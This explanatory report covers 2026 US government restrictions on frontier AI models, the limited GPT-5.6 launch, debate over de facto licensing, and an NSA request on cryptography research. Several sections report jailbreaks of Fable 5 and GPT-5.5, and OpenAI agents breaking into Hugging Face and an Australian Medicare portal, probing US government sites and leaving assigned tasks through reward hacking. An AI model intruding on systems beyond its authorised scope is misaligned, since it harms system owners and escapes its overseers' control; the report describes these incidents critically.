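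David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known of these before the release, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, had them too.

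In both accounts, someone got past Fable's safeguards, but the accounts differ on how much damage that person could then have done. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). This is useful expert opinion, but not a survey of the industry.

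The government relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 was the more powerful model, so officials may have been more concerned about public access than about the models' abilities. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the two models no longer needed an export license (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

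### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Sam Altman instead announced "bad news" that day, saying the model would launch in a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 customers got access, and OpenAI didn't name them.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. But in a memo to staff, quoted in Park's *The Federal Gate*, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to employees.

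OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and global partners, among others. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a broad launch while it worked with the administration on the framework. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". OpenAI launched the model broadly the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

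### Whether this amounts to licensing

On 29 June, Lee (2026) was already calling the process licensing in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. In August, Adam Conner argued at length in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government was setting the standards, deciding who got early access and telling companies when they could release a model, all without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI had agreed to the GPT-5.6 preview two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and Conner considered that an implicit threat to every other developer.

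The description is fair in practice, although OpenAI's position differed from an ordinary license applicant's. No known law or public order stopped the company from launching on 26 June. But OpenAI's customers could not read the requirements or appeal a refusal, as license applicants normally can. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or process.

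Conner works for a think tank that often opposes the administration, but accepts in the August article that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar proposal days before the Commerce letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protection against political favoritism.

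The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, that this left basic matters unclear, including which models the framework covers and who may see it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the test questions could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggested keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so developers would know whether their models were under review.

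Conner also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the Five Eyes allies that OpenAI began briefing in April. If the framework delays such sharing, the UK AISI could lose the chance to test a model before attackers can use it, even if OpenAI wants to provide it.

### Why OpenAI's cyber model went ahead in June

On 22 June, ten days into the ban on Anthropic's models, OpenAI released its updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. No official objected publicly, although the model had scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the CyberGym test. The White House and OpenAI did not respond to Axios' requests for comment for its article *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*.

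| Model | Intended users | Government action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public | Export controls on 12 June | Offline until 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Small approved group | The same export controls | Partly restored on 26 June |
| Updated GPT-5.5-Cyber | About 30 partners at first | No public objection | Released on 22 June |
| GPT-5.6 | General public | Request to limit the launch | About 20 customers on 26 June, general release on 9 July |

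The number of users explains part of the difference. CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partners could use the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber at first, whereas anyone could use Fable 5. But Anthropic had also restricted access to Mythos 5, and the export controls still covered it.

The reported jailbreak could be another reason, but the UK AISI had jailbroken GPT-5.5 too, so a jailbreak alone doesn't distinguish the two companies. OpenAI changed its safeguards afterward, while Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix its model. If Sacks is right, officials were reacting to that refusal, whereas Anthropic's account would mean they treated similar weaknesses differently.

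OpenAI also emphasized its continuing talks with the government about the model. But Anthropic had talked to officials before its own launch, so talks alone weren't enough to avoid restrictions.

Politics may also have influenced the export order. Axios cited reports that personality clashes had contributed to it, and Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

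Four days after the GPT-5.5-Cyber release, however, the government restricted an OpenAI model. This counts against the theory that the government was concerned only with Anthropic, and Lee took it as a sign of policy for the whole industry. But OpenAI got a request before its launch and its customers lost nothing they already had, while Anthropic got a legal order three days after its launch and had to shut down a service in use. Most plausibly, officials were worried about security, and their bad relations with Anthropic made them act more harshly. They have not disclosed why they treated the companies differently.

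### What OpenAI's agents did

The June restrictions concerned who could use a model once a company released it, but some of OpenAI's most serious incidents that summer involved no customers.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July during internal tests. Weeks earlier, the company had described one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as better at finding and fixing flaws than at "reliably carrying out end-to-end attacks". That may still have been true, since one successful intrusion doesn't show that a model can carry out attacks reliably. OpenAI had also warned that its benchmark thresholds could not capture every way a model might be used. The incident showed that a model below the "critical" level on OpenAI's scale could do real damage.

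The Australian government didn't learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal in June. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but the incident was "completely unacceptable". A government that relies on OpenAI to help secure its networks needs to hear about such a breach quickly, even if little was lost. The remedy depends on whether the company was slow to detect the breach or slow to report it.

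On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, along with data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agents had used the commission's credentials, reached nonpublic information or changed its systems.

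The same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a simple hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department said it had found no evidence of an impact on its website or databases. Transluce also found agents misusing sites at other federal agencies, including the Justice and Commerce Departments, and in five states. It could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the report.

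These incidents varied widely in severity. An agent that reads public statistics without being asked does little harm, but an attempted hack is a problem even when it fails. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases were actual intrusions. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents could unintentionally intrude on government systems, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*.

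These incidents weaken OpenAI's broader claim that it can deploy such models safely. They are not evidence that it admitted the wrong customers, because none involved a vetted government using GPT-5.4-Cyber. But an agency that joins the program relies on OpenAI to control OpenAI's own agents as well as its other customers. The government's new role wouldn't necessarily prevent similar incidents. Altman said the company's review covered its agents' internet access "during training and evaluation", whereas the June framework deals mainly with access before release. A developer could follow the framework and still lose control of a model months before that stage.

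### OpenAI's response and GPT-6 Cyber

In early August, OpenAI delayed its next general model, Astra, because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in OpenAI's own safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). There was no reported government request for the delay.

OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The company strengthened the safeguards against jailbreaks, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored more of its use for misaligned behavior. It reported that Astra stayed within authorized boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. That partly offsets the improvement, because even rare violations can do damage if nobody notices them.

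GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI worked to make it less prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by any means. Such a model may ignore the limits of a test and leave its assigned task.

*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports on the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, but not on how often it exceeds its authorized scope. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, including 588 that were previously unknown. The Linux total was more than five times that of a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Shao doesn't report whether the two studies used the same time and computing power, so some of the increase may reflect a bigger search.

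An agent that leaves its assigned task can do more damage if it can also exploit hundreds of flaws in software that runs much of the internet. OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks. Google had by then taken a similar approach, offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

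### The NSA's request on cryptography

By December the government's requests covered research inside the companies as well as the release of models. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets computers verify each other's identity. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

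The request is easy to defend on security grounds. A software flaw usually affects one product, and its maker can patch it. A weakness in a widely used cryptographic method could affect thousands of products at once, and replacing the method could take years. But the NSA has a conflict of interest, as it does with software flaws, because it could benefit from a weakness that stays secret. With this request, it would also be influencing the research itself.

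OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement that announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that no one can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. In April, OpenAI had made much the same argument for giving defenders its cyber models quickly.
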